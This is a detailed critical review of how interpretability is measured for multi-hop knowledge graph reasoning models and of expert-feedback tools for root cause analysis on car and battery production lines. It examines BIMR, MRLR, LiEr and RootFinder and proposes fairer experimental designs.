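Lv and colleagues based their 2021 benchmark, BIMR (Benchmark to detect the Interpretability of Multi-hop Reasoning), on human labels. They linked the entities of FB15k-237 with relations from Wikidata, which are easier to read than Freebase's. The resulting graph has 15,817 entities and 176,524 triples. They hid 5% of the triples for testing, then searched the training triples for every path of up to three links between the two ends of each hidden triple. The search found about 16 million paths.

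There were too many paths to label, so the researchers replaced the entities in each path with variables, which left 96,019 different rules. After experts had scored a sample of 500 from each group, the researchers used AnyBURL to decide which rules were worth labelling.

| Rules | Number of rules | Number of paths | Average score in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL confidence of 0.01 or more | 15,458 | 14.8 million | 0.216 |
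| AnyBURL confidence below 0.01 | 5,534 | 0.7 million | 0.005 |
| Not found by AnyBURL | 75,027 | 0.8 million | 0.069 |

For each of the 15,458 rules in the first group, annotators looked at up to ten real paths, 102,694 in total. They marked each path as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the rule's score was the average for its paths. Lv and colleagues also tried offering two or four options, but the labels were less accurate. Every rule in the other two groups received the average score of the sample from its group.

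A model's result on BIMR consists of three numbers:

- **Path recall** is the share of hidden triples for which the model finds at least one path to the correct answer.
- **Local interpretability** is the average score of the paths it finds, counting only its top path to the correct answer for each triple.
- **Global interpretability** is path recall multiplied by local interpretability.

Suppose the model finds a path to the correct answer for eight of ten hidden triples. Two of the paths are reasonable, two partially reasonable and four unreasonable. Path recall is 0.8, local interpretability is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.375, and global interpretability is 0.3. Wrong answers don't enter the calculation, even if the model ranks them first.

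### How nine models did in 2021

The table shows the results multiplied by 100. If Lv and colleagues tested several versions of a model, the table shows the version with the highest global interpretability. MultiHop is the walker of Lin and colleagues, and DIVINE is a walker that learns by imitation. AMIE+ and RuLES, like AnyBURL, mine rules from the graph.

| Model | Type | Path recall | Local interpretability | Global interpretability |
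|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | Rule learner | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| AMIE+ | Rule learner | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| RuLES | Rule learner | 91.7 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| NeuralLP | Rule learner | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| RuleGuider | Walker | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| MultiHop | Walker | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| DIVINE | Walker | 67.0 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| MINERVA | Walker | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| R2D2 | Walker | 7.1 | 31.5 | 2.2 |
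| Best available path every time | Upper bound | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The best walker, RuleGuider, scored 30.6, which is 51.7% below the upper bound of 63.4, while AnyBURL was 40% below that bound. NeuralLP shows why the product matters, because its paths were by far the best but it found one for only a tenth of the triples.

The best score the graph allows is far below 100, because for many facts the graph contains no fully reasonable path, and feedback cannot create one. A developer should therefore compare a model's score with this upper bound.

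RuleGuider rewards a walker for following confident rules. Lv and colleagues conclude that this works, but their full results are more mixed. They ran RuleGuider and MultiHop with three embedding models each, and RuleGuider's paths were better with all three. With TuckER, however, RuleGuider found far fewer paths, so its global score was lower than MultiHop's (24.7 compared with 26.3).

### When a path takes its rule's score

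BIMR gives every path the score of its rule, which can hide differences between paths. Suppose a rule concludes that people speak a language if it is an official language of the country they live in. The path is convincing for somebody in Portugal, which has one official language, but much weaker for somebody in Belgium, which has three. Both paths get the same score, so a model that uses the rule only where it is convincing doesn't score higher for doing so.

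Averaging also removes some noise. One rule in the benchmark concludes that musicians play the instrument their occupation uses. The path from Sheryl Crow through "guitarist" to "guitar" scored 1, but the same path from Carly Simon scored 0.5. The difference must come from the annotators or from what they knew about the two singers.

Lv and colleagues checked the shortcut by having people directly label 300 paths from each model. Three annotators labeled each path, and the researchers kept the path if at least two agreed. The benchmark's global scores differed from these direct scores by an average of 1.8 points across all models, which they take as evidence that the benchmark is accurate.

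However, the average hides the fact that walkers compared better with rule miners under direct labelling than on the benchmark. MINERVA scored 19.8 on the benchmark but 25.3 under direct labelling, while AMIE+ fell from 32.4 to 26.5, behind the best versions of MultiHop and RuleGuider. AnyBURL still scored highest, at 35.9, but its lead over the best walker shrank from 7.4 points to 5.8. The choice of rules to label may explain part of this, because a walker gets only 0.069 for a good path that AnyBURL missed.

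Dividing each model's direct score by its path recall gives the quality of the paths it found, as people rated them. AnyBURL and MINERVA both score about 36 on this measure, so AnyBURL's advantage over MINERVA came from finding a path for almost every triple.

The researchers also built versions of the benchmark that used a rule's confidence instead of human labels to decide whether the rule counted as reasonable. These versions were off by 12 to 19 points on average, and MINERVA scored between 0.4 and 5.4 on them. Confidence is a poor substitute for human labels here, as it was with the pepper rule.

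### What later tests found

Walkers did even worse in *SQUIRE* (2022). The paper's model, also called SQUIRE, writes out a path one step at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. The researchers used BIMR's three levels to label paths to correct answers in the original FB15k-237. They found 2.1% of the paths reasonable for MINERVA, 2.1% for MultiHop and 7.3% for SQUIRE. These percentages would fit 2, 2 and 7 paths out of 96, so the sample may have been small. The researchers also found that more than 70% of the queries had no reasonable path in the graph, which explains much of why the percentages were so low.

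In *Theseus in the Graph*, Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) adapted the same three models to answer questions in ordinary language, then compared each model's top path with a reference path that came with the question. They used two graphs. Kinship covers two families with 24 people and is unrelated to the Alyawarra graph of the same name. MQuAKE-ST has about 700,000 facts from Wikidata.

In the table, overlap measures how far the relations in the two paths agree, regardless of order, from 0 if they share none to 1 if they use the same ones. The last two rows are for comparison and show a random walk that ignores the question and the shortest path to an answer supplied in advance. The MQuAKE-ST figures are for questions with a single answer.

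| | Right answer first, Kinship | Overlap, Kinship | Right answer first, MQuAKE-ST | Overlap, MQuAKE-ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 94% | 0.44 | 88% | 0.83 |
| MultiHop | 92% | 0.27 | 72% | 0.34 |
| SQUIRE | 41% | 0.61 | 60% | 0.84 |
| Random walk | – | 0.26 | – | 0.06 |
| Shortest path | – | 0.35 | – | 0.50 |

On Kinship, MultiHop answered 92% of the questions correctly, but its paths were barely closer to the reference than a random walk's. SQUIRE was right less than half as often but followed the reference much more closely. Without the random walk for comparison, MultiHop's similarity score of 0.27 could look like modest success.

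*SPARK* (2026) interprets high accuracy with low overlap as a lack of genuine reasoning over several steps. This is too strict, because the walker can reach the right answer by a different valid path. If the question asks for the husband of somebody's mother and the walker goes straight to the person's father, the overlap is 0, but in most families the path is sensible. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that other valid routes may exist and present their measures only as agreement with the reference.

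None of these studies tested a model before and after people corrected its reasoning. They do show that producing good answers is different from producing good paths, and that path scores depend on the graph and on who or what approves the paths.

### Mean reciprocal localisation rank

Wehner's measure, mean reciprocal localisation rank (MRLR), works like MRR but uses the ranks of paths instead of answers. For each query, a program goes down the model's list of paths until it finds one that matches a region of interest, the thesis's term for an approved pattern. MRLR is 1 divided by that path's rank, averaged over all queries.

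MINERVA's three most probable paths for Israel's continent, in the graph with the pepper relation, were:

1. Israel → consumesPepperFrom → Africa
2. Israel → neighbourOf → Egypt → consumesPepperFrom → Africa
3. Israel → neighbourOf → Lebanon → inRegion → West Asia → regionInContinent → Asia

Only the third path matches an approved pattern, so this query adds 1/3 to the sum for MRLR. For MRR, the two paths to Africa count as one answer, so Asia ranks second and the query adds 1/2.

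MRLR does not depend on whether the matching path ends on the right answer, so it is separate from accuracy. But a path from Israel through Egypt to Africa, which gives the wrong continent, would get the full score if it ranked first, because the list includes the neighbour pattern despite its exceptions.

### LiEr's results

Wehner tested LiEr on seven datasets. Countries S1, S2 and S3 are the three tasks of the countries benchmark, in order of difficulty. Family records relationships between 3,007 people. Locations and Sports are small parts of NELL, a graph that a program built from web pages. Clever Hans Countries is S3 with the pepper relation added.

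The rivals include two versions of NTP, the Neural Theorem Prover, which learns rules as vectors. NTP-λ trains together with an embedding model. The figures are averages over ten training runs, beginning with MRR:

| Dataset | NTP | NTP-λ | NeuralLP | MINERVA | LiEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Countries S2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Countries S3 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
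| Family | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Locations | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Sports | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Clever Hans Countries | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

The MRLR figures are:

| Dataset | NTP | NTP-λ | NeuralLP | MINERVA | LiEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Countries S2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
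| Countries S3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Family | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Locations | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Sports | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Clever Hans Countries | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Clever Hans Countries is the only dataset on which LiEr beats every other method on both MRR and MRLR. Wehner writes that LiEr also did best on both measures on S3, but NTP, NTP-λ and NeuralLP all have a higher MRLR on that dataset. On Family, Locations and Sports, LiEr's MRLR is 0.03 to 0.09 higher than MINERVA's, and its MRR is 0 to 0.04 higher. These gains are small, given that LiEr received a steady supply of correct feedback.

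On Clever Hans Countries, where the pepper relation turns wrong only in the test data, MINERVA scored 0.23 on MRR and 0.22 on MRLR, while LiEr scored 0.86 on both. For Israel, LiEr gave a probability of 0.78 to the path through Lebanon and West Asia. Its next two paths also led to Asia, one through Syria and Iraq and the other through Jordan.

The difference is too large to be chance. In Wehner's table, LiEr's spread over the ten runs is 0.08, labelled as a variance. If that label is right, the standard deviation is about 0.28, so some runs probably went badly wrong. Even with that much spread, the gap between the two averages is about five times its standard error.

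More than half of the gap is unrelated to pepper, though. LiEr led MINERVA by 0.63 on Clever Hans Countries, but it already led by 0.36 on S3, which has no pepper relation. Wehner attributes MINERVA's trouble on S3 to a bias towards short paths, which earn rewards in training but often stop at a region in the test. The feedback given to LiEr specified which longer paths to look for.

### Right answers with an MRLR of zero

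One of the clearest differences between the two measures was on S3, where NTP had an MRLR of 1.00 but an MRR of 0.28. NTP used the shorter patterns that solve S1 and S2. These patterns are on the approved list, but S3 removes many of the facts they need, so they often failed to produce a correct answer.

NeuralLP did the opposite on Locations, with an MRR of 0.99 and an MRLR of 0.00. Wehner blames a statistical shortcut. The rule that NeuralLP learned can be written like this:

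cityLocatedInCountry(C, A) ← cityLocatedInCountry(C, B) and cityLocatedInCountry(B, A)

Here B is a city, and Wehner calls the rule invalid because a city can't be located in another city. But the thesis also explains that this graph uses the relation loosely, to link cities in the same country as well as cities to their countries. If it links Utrecht to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to the Netherlands, then Utrecht must be in the Netherlands, so the inference is sound even though the relation is badly named.

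NeuralLP's MRLR of 0.01 on Sports has a similar cause. There, the relation personBelongsToOrganization also links people who belong to the same organisation. If Anna is in the same team as Ben, and Ben is in team C, then Anna is in team C. Wehner sensibly recommends correcting both graphs. Until then, an MRLR near zero doesn't show that NeuralLP reasoned badly on them, because a judge who knew how each graph used these relations might well approve both rules.

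The approved list contains errors of its own. One pattern for Locations is:

stateHasCapital(X, Y) ← stateLocatedInCountry(X, Z) and cityCapitalOfCountry(Y, Z)

According to this pattern, a state's capital is the capital of its country. Bavaria is in Germany, and Germany's capital is Berlin, so the pattern gives Berlin as the capital of Bavaria. The correct answer is Munich. A model that used this pattern to answer Berlin would get full marks on MRLR. According to another pattern, for Family, anyone who has a niece is an aunt, though the person could be an uncle.

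Wehner wrote the lists from knowledge of the subject and published them with the code, *LiEr*, so others can check them. The errors show that a second person needs to check a list written by one person, even for small graphs with few relations.

### Training and testing on the same list

In all seven experiments, a program replaced the human judge and used the list of approved patterns to give feedback. MRLR then measured how high those same patterns ranked. LiEr's MRLR of 0.86 on Clever Hans Countries therefore shows that LiEr learned what the program rewarded, but it is not independent evidence that people would find the reasoning better.

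Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, had the same difficulty with a measure based on counting. They define a path's spuriousness as the share of wrong answers to the query among all the end points reached by following the same relations from the same entity. In their example, one path goes from Tom to his teacher to MIT, where the teacher works and Tom was educated. Tom was educated everywhere his teachers work, so the path's spuriousness is 0. Another path goes from Tom to his country of birth, to people born there, and to the universities they have visited. Two of its three end points are wrong, so its spuriousness is 2/3.

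Jiang and colleagues used this number both in the walker's reward and in the test. On UMLS, a medical graph, their reasonableness score (100 minus the average spuriousness in per cent) rose from 65.3 for MultiHop to 87.3. As evidence that the score is valid, they point out that AMIE+ scores higher than the walkers, but this is weak confirmation because AMIE+ chooses its rules by a similar count.

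Such a test can miss poor reasoning like the pepper path. Hungary has one pepper link, which leads to Europe, so the path has a spuriousness of 0. If the graph lists Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Egypt as Israel's neighbours, the neighbour path has a spuriousness of 1/4, because Egypt leads to Africa. A walker trained and tested on this measure could therefore improve its score by switching from neighbours to pepper.

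Using a language model as the judge would not remove the problem if the same model also chose the training data. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) had language models rate the coherence of generated paths from 1 to 5, because there were no correct paths to compare them with, and reports an average of 3.9. It also suggests using the ratings to select paths for training. If developers did that, they would need a different judge for the test.

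LiEr's MRR of 0.86 is stronger evidence than its MRLR, because the correct continents come from the graph and not from the list of patterns. The MRR result shows that comparisons between paths can steer a walker away from a shortcut that always works in training. Whether comparisons are a good way to do this depends on how well competing methods could have done with the same knowledge.

### What the rivals were not told

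LiEr's simulated judge knew the correct answer to each training query and the patterns that lead to it. MINERVA, NTP and NeuralLP learned only from the triples. Anyone who has a list of approved patterns could use it in simpler ways:

- **Apply the patterns directly.** A short program could follow every approved pattern from Israel and count the results. Lebanon, Syria and Jordan lead to Asia and Egypt leads to Africa, so the program answers "Asia" by three votes to one. It needs no training. Its MRLR would be 1.00 wherever an approved path exists, since it produces no other kind of path.
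- **Reward the patterns.** PoLo already adds a bonus to MINERVA's reward for paths that match a list.
- **Ban the planted relation.** Blocking pepper links for questions about continents takes one line of code.

Wehner tried none of these, so the experiments compare a model that has expert knowledge with models that have none. They can't show that preferences are a better way to supply that knowledge than rules or a ban.

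The settings may also have favoured LiEr. Wehner chose LiEr's settings with an automatic search, but ran the rival path-based models with default settings unless their developers had published better ones for the dataset. Tuning is a risk for every model in Clever Hans Countries, because the pepper relation is still correct in the validation data, so the version with the best validation score may be the one that relies most on pepper.

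MRLR also gives no credit for good reasoning that is not on the list. In a graph with capital cities, a model could follow a sound path from Hungary to Budapest to Europe, but the path would earn no credit if the list covered only regions and neighbours. *AdaPath* (2026), which concerns questions about biomedical graphs, describes the same fault in a measure that requires exact reference triples, and adds a language model's rating of each path's relevance. The fault favours LiEr because its training steers it towards the listed patterns, while a rival may find an equally good pattern that is not listed.

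### MINERVA scores 95 in one study and 0.49 in another

The S3 scores reported by Das and colleagues can't be compared directly with Wehner's because the two studies used different metrics. Das and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve and reported 95.1 out of 100 for MINERVA and 92.2 for NeuralLP. Wehner used MRR and reported 0.49 for MINERVA and 0.05 for NeuralLP.

The first measure pools the candidate answers for all test countries and checks whether the right ones score higher than the wrong ones. The task's designers defined the five continents as the only candidates for each country. MRR, as Wehner describes it, ranks the correct continent among all entities in the graph, including 23 regions and 244 countries.

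Suppose a walker starts at Israel and ends at West Asia with probability 0.5, Lebanon with 0.3, Asia with 0.15 and Africa with 0.05. The correct answer, Asia, ranks third among all entities, for a reciprocal rank of 0.33, but first among the continents, for a reciprocal rank of 1. The most likely endpoint, West Asia, is a region, which fits Wehner's observation that MINERVA often got stuck at a region.

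It might also explain the strangely low scores of the embedding models. The relation locatedIn links countries to regions as well as to continents. If an embedding model ranked the right continent ahead of the other four but behind 22 wrong regions, its reciprocal rank would be 1/23, or about 0.04, which matches Wehner's figure for DistMult on S1. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and differences in training could have contributed. MINERVA's results were also far more stable in the original study than in Wehner's.

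Settling the matter would require calculating both measures from the same training runs. For now, LiEr's lead on S3 holds for the harder task of picking the continent out of the whole graph, and it may be much smaller when the choice is between five continents. The benchmark also has only 20 test countries, so each one accounts for 5% of the score, even with ten training runs.

### A fairer test

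A better experiment would separate the knowledge that people supply from the method that uses it. The first step is to give the same knowledge to several models:

| Model | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| MINERVA | Right answers |
| MINERVA with a ban | Right answers, with pepper links blocked for questions about continents |
| MINERVA with a bonus | Right answers and the list of approved patterns |
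| Pattern program | The list alone, without training |
| LiEr with the simulated judge | Comparisons based on the list |
| LiEr with people | Comparisons by people who haven't seen the list |
| LiEr with random replies | As many comparisons, answered at random |

All the models should get the same amount of tuning. If the pattern program does as well as LiEr with the simulated judge, the comparisons were an inefficient way to pass on a list. LiEr's score with random replies shows how much of its performance comes from its design rather than from the judgements.

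The developer could hold some patterns back from training and use them in the test. In training, the judge could approve only paths through regions, and the test could then count other sound paths as well. In Family, people could compare paths for half of the relations, and the test could use the other half. The developer could also plant two shortcut relations, pepper and salt, but leave salt out of the comparisons. A model that avoids pepper but switches to salt has learned to avoid only one relation.

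BIMR, which Wehner did not use, would suit this part of the test. Its labels come from people who were not involved with LiEr. A developer could turn the labels for some relations into comparisons and keep the rest for scoring. Since all of BIMR's paths end at correct answers, the developer would need to add some that end at wrong ones.

**The developer should change the test data in more than one way.** Each model should answer the same queries with the pepper relation intact, missing, randomly shuffled, and pointing to the wrong continent. A model that does not use the pepper relation will give nearly the same answers each time. The developer should choose the settings either before the experiment or on data in which pepper is already unreliable. This test needs no list or judges, so it is the easiest way to check whether a model still depends on a known shortcut.

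**Let people judge the paths without knowing where they came from.** These judges should not be the people who gave the feedback. They would see each model's top path for the same queries, in mixed order and with the answer covered. BIMR's check included only paths to correct answers, but here the top path should count whatever its answer is. The developer can then sort the results into four groups:

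| | Steps support the answer | Steps don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Region path to Europe | Pepper path to Europe |
| Wrong answer | Path through Egypt to Africa | Pepper path to Africa |

The main result should be the share of queries in the top left cell. MRR doesn't distinguish between the two cells in the top row, and MRLR doesn't distinguish between the two in the left column. The results should include paths on which the judges disagree. Lv and colleagues dropped paths on which no two annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

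The same test should include a random walk and the shortest path to the answer, as in the study by Hernandez and colleagues, because some approved paths may be easy to hit by chance in a small graph.

A developer needs more judged paths to detect a smaller improvement. If about a third of a model's paths are good, 300 judged paths per model give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 34% to 37%, about the size of LiEr's gain in MRLR over MINERVA on Locations, would take around 4,000 paths per model. Judging the models on the same queries reduces this number somewhat.

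## Two systems for fault finding in a car factory

Wehner also tried expert feedback in electric vehicle production, using two systems that search for the origin of a defect, a task known as root cause analysis. In the earlier system, RootFinder, engineers directly correct a graph of causes and effects. The later system, LiEr, learns from comparisons between paths.

### A defect as a query

A battery may fail its final test because of a fault many steps earlier, such as a weak weld or too little adhesive. To find the source, a team of engineers and data scientists usually works through process diagrams, logs of past faults, its own scripts and observations on the factory floor. This is slow and expensive, and the production line may stand still in the meantime.

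A developer describes the line as a knowledge graph to turn the search into link prediction. The line contains stations that carry out process steps in a fixed order, and sensors measure variables such as pressure or temperature at each step. The missing fact is a link from the faulty measurement to its source, so the query is (faulty variable, rootCause, ?). The answer is another variable or a station, and the path shows the engineer where to look.

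Factory data contain misleading patterns too. In one of Wehner's examples, the amount of adhesive and the heat input are correlated, but only because the machine operator influences both. A program given only the two measurements may infer that adhesive affects heat, and an engineer who then adjusts the adhesive will not fix the fault.

### How RootFinder learns and takes corrections

Wehner, Kertel and Wewerka (2024), in *Interactive and Intelligent Root Cause Analysis in Manufacturing*, describe how RootFinder learns a causal Bayesian network. In this kind of graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The system works in four steps:

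1. **Read the order of the process.** A measurement can't affect anything measured in an earlier step, so the program rules out all arrows that run backwards in time.
2. **Order the remaining variables.** The knowledge graph doesn't settle the order of variables from the same station, so the program estimates it from the data.
3. **Fit a formula for each variable.** One example is heat input = f₁(humidity) + f₂(amount of adhesive) + noise, where f₁ and f₂ are curves learned from the data. The program draws an arrow only from variables that clearly contribute.
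4. **Show the possible causes.** The engineer searches for the faulty variable, and the screen highlights the chains of arrows leading to it, such as pressure → amount of adhesive → heat input.

If an arrow is wrong, the expert can select it and forbid it. The expert can also class a variable as a root, a leaf or irrelevant. A root, such as air humidity, is not affected by any other sensor variable. A leaf, such as a measurement from the last step, does not affect any other variable. An irrelevant variable neither affects other variables nor is affected by them. The knowledge graph stores these statements, and the next training run leaves out every arrow they exclude.

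The graph on the screen is the model itself, so correcting it changes later predictions, whereas correcting a separate explainer might not. Other developers have since built similar tools. *CausalTrace* (2025), for example, also lets factory staff edit a learned causal graph and ranks the likely causes of a fault.

### How far one edit reaches

The production line in the RootFinder tests had 53 stations, 96 process steps and 1,683 sensor variables. Each variable could in principle affect any of the other 1,682, so there are 1,683 × 1,682 = 2,830,806 possible arrows. The table shows how many of them a single edit can rule out.

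| Edit | What the expert states | Arrows ruled out, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid one arrow | Pressure does not affect weight | 1 |
| Class as a root | No sensor variable affects humidity | 1,682 |
| Class as a leaf | Heat input affects no sensor variable | 1,682 |
| Class as irrelevant | Sorting time neither affects anything nor depends on anything | 3,364 |

Classing a variable as a root can therefore replace 1,682 separate bans. It can also be an easier judgement, because an expert who knows that humidity comes from outside the process doesn't have to consider the other variables one by one.

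The order of the process steps reduces this reach. If the variables were spread evenly over 96 steps in a single sequence, the order alone would rule out about 1.4 million arrows, nearly half of the total. Classifying a variable from the first step as a root would then exclude fewer than 20 more, though it would still exclude all 1,682 for a variable from the last step.

Most of the excluded arrows would never have appeared on the screen anyway. *Learning Causal Graphs in Manufacturing Domains using Structural Equation Models* (Kertel, Harmeling and Pauly, 2022) applied the same learning algorithm to battery modules at BMW and obtained 859 arrows between 491 variables, an average of fewer than two causes per variable. In a graph this sparse, a root edit typically removes one or two visible arrows. It also prevents wrong arrows that data from a different day might otherwise produce in later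 runs.

An engineer's mistake also affects everyone who uses RootFinder. If the engineer wrongly classes a variable as a root, the system can no longer show the variable's true cause.

### Faster learning and fewer arrows

Wehner, Kertel and Wewerka trained the network with random selections of 25%, 50% and 75% of the information in the knowledge graph, and with all of it, and repeated the experiment five times. Learning time fell by 79.0% with more information. This matters because Kertel and colleagues found that, without the prior knowledge, the standard version of the algorithm did not finish in a reasonable time on the BMW data.

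However, ruling out arrows doesn't always save time. In *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021) tested many kinds of expert knowledge with several algorithms and found that a smaller search space did not always reduce computation. They suggest that the knowledge may sometimes conflict with the data.

The number of inferred arrows fell by 60.6% in the RootFinder experiment. Wehner and colleagues call the lost arrows spurious but don't report checking them individually. An arrow that runs backwards in time is certainly wrong, so many of the lost arrows probably were spurious. But a program usually draws fewer arrows when fewer are permitted, whether or not the forbidden ones were wrong, and the 60.6% figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining arrows are right.

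The experiment also does not measure the benefit of interactive correction. Most of the 2,143 relations recorded for this line describe its layout, since each of the 1,683 variables needs one to connect it to its process step. A factory could get much of the measured benefit by importing its process plan, without asking experts to judge any arrows.

### Three fewer errors in 100 graphs

A separate experiment tested the effect of a single correction. The researchers ran the algorithm on 100 random samples of eight sensor variables and compared each resulting graph with what experts knew about the causes. The average error was 0.47, and it fell to 0.44 after an expert forbade one arrow. The researchers describe this as an improvement of almost 6%.

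Kertel and colleagues define this error as the number of known arrows that the program missed plus the number of arrows it drew that experts know to be absent. So the 100 graphs contained 47 errors before the correction and 44 afterwards.

Three errors are too few to show a reliable gain. The error varied between graphs with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so each average has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the improvement. Comparing each graph's error before and after the correction would remove much of this variation, but the researchers report no such paired test. Even if three graphs had each lost one error and the other 97 had stayed the same, the evidence would be weak, because if graphs that changed were equally likely to have improved or worsened, all three would improve one time in eight.

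A better test could follow *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), which compares two simulated experts over 20 random seeds with a paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) and counts how often one is significantly better than the other.

Prior knowledge as a whole had a much larger effect in Kertel and colleagues' experiment. Over 500 repetitions on the measurements of one component, the average error was 3.496 without prior knowledge and 1.120 with it. An important part of that knowledge is the fixed order of the stations, which is available without anyone correcting the graph.

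Letting experts specify arrows that must exist might also achieve more. *Causal discovery using dynamically requested knowledge* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2023) describes a comparison of ten kinds of expert knowledge in which this kind generally improved accuracy the most. Errors fell by about 20% when experts supplied a fifth of the true arrows and by 60% when they supplied half. RootFinder's learning algorithm uses experts' knowledge only to exclude arrows, so it doesn't benefit from an expert who knows that pressure affects the amount of adhesive.

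RootFinder also leaves the expert to find the mistakes. Kitson and Constantinou built an algorithm that queries an expert about the least certain relationships, and in simulations this generally helped more than knowledge supplied in advance. In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025), selecting the questions also improved the graph more than choosing them at random, using a simulated expert who was right 90% of the time.

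### Four experts try RootFinder

Four process experts at a German car manufacturer tested RootFinder for the thesis. They first explored it freely, then looked for the cause of a fault in a particular variable, such as a weld's status, during a given period. They described what they saw as they worked and added corrections.

All four experts used the search function to quickly find the faulty variable and the path leading to it. They considered the path plausible and said they could easily turn it into an inspection of the production process. One noticed a variable that should have been a leaf and reclassified it. The experts agreed that the tool was practical and would speed up investigations compared with their own scripts.

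They had several complaints:

- The full graph had too many variables and arrows to explore freely, so they wanted to see only those relevant to the fault.
- Each edit affected at most two variables, which seemed too little in a graph with thousands.
- They didn't know every variable well enough to set firm rules for it. One proposed a log of changes and a way for colleagues to check one another's edits.
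- Retraining after a correction took 15 to 30 minutes.

The second complaint is fair for bans on single arrows but less so for classing variables, because classing one variable can exclude arrows from or to all the others.

The retraining time is a more serious obstacle. An expert who waited for the result of every correction could make only 16 to 32 in an eight-hour shift. The experts suggested updating the model in small steps. A developer could also hide a forbidden arrow immediately and retrain overnight, though other arrows might replace it in the new graph.

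A faster algorithm may help as well. In Kertel and colleagues' small test, an alternative that also used the order of the process had nearly the same average error (1.108) and took 0.013 seconds instead of 1 second, though its results varied more between samples.

Wehner doesn't report whether the path the experts found plausible led to the actual cause of the fault. The claim that RootFinder speeds up fault finding is also based on the experts' impression, because nobody timed investigations with and without it.

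### LiEr on a battery line

LiEr was meant to solve two of these problems, since its users don't have to write firm rules and it should tolerate some mistaken replies. Philipp Kosel, a master's student supervised by Wehner, carried out most of the trial. It used data from a high-voltage battery assembly line in Dingolfing, Germany. The researchers reduced the line's knowledge graph to 375 entities, including 176 sensor variables, 88 stations and 53 process steps.

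The line produces so few faults that the data contained almost no real ones. The researchers therefore invented 1,338 cause links of nine types, such as problems with humidity, temperature or welding. Each link belonged to its own batch of 100 faulty parts. To make the faults detectable, they added two standard deviations to the measurements along the path between fault and cause.

All the faults appeared at testing steps, and their causes followed two patterns:

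- Faulty variable → its substep → its process step → the preceding process step → a substep → the variable that caused the fault
- Faulty variable → its substep → its process step → the preceding process step → the station that caused the fault

At each entity, the walker also received three numbers calculated from the faulty batch: how much the measurements varied, how many were outside their limits and how often the station produced faulty measurements. The researchers used 1,070 of the cause links for training, 134 for validation and 134 for testing. A simulated judge again supplied all 120 preferences, and no engineer compared paths for the evaluation.

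The invented faults were simpler than many real ones. As Wehner acknowledges, real measurements can drift together at several stations, sensors can fail intermittently, and normal values can differ between versions of a product. The distance between fault and cause was also short. The walker could follow five links, enough to reach a variable one process step back, but reaching one ten steps back would take 14.

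A path of this kind also gives a human judge little to assess. It shows that the suspected variable comes before the fault, but so does every other variable measured in that earlier step. The evidence for choosing one over the others is in the three numbers, which are not part of the path. An engineer who saw only the path could reject an impossible order of events but couldn't tell whether humidity or weight caused the fault.

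### A score with no second place

LiEr averaged 0.4375 on both MRR and Hits@1 over ten training runs. Unlike Hits@1, MRR also gives credit when the correct cause ranks below first, so the two scores can be equal only if the correct cause always either ranked first or received no credit.

LiEr's observed MRR means that in about 56% of cases the engineer would get a wrong answer and no useful alternative. If half of those wrong answers had the correct cause in second place, the MRR would have been 0.58. The lack of alternatives could be because the walker always takes the most probable step during testing and so produces a single answer instead of a list.

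Wehner nevertheless concludes that the MRR "indicates meaningful ranking ability". The MRR shows how often the first answer was right but is not evidence that LiEr can rank the remaining candidates. Wehner also attributes some errors to near-ties between plausible causes in the same part of the process. If so, a longer list of answers should often include the correct one, and an engineer could check the first three.

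The average of 0.4375 doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers across all the test queries. Ten runs on 134 queries produce 1,340 answers, of which 586 right would give 0.4373 and 587 right would give 0.4381. The researchers may have scored only complete batches, because LiEr processed queries in batches of 64 and 0.4375 is exactly 28 out of 64.

### What the score needs beside it

The researchers ran no other method on the battery data and report no score for LiEr without the 120 preferences, so it is unclear whether a simpler method would have done better or how much the preferences contributed.

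A random choice among all 264 variables and stations is too weak a baseline, since it would be right only about 0.4% of the time. The graph averages two successor links and about three variables per process step. If the testing steps are typical, a program that followed the approved pattern would find six or seven candidate variables, and a random choice among them would be right about 15% of the time. A better baseline would choose the candidate whose measurements were most often outside their limits. This simple rule might do very well, because the researchers created the faults by shifting measurements.

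LiEr's query may also have contained a clue to the answer. The nine types of cause link have names such as hasHumidityRootCause. If the query included one of these names, it specified the kind of cause, which an engineer facing a new fault would not know. Wehner describes the query with a general root-cause relation and doesn't explain how this relation corresponds to the nine names.

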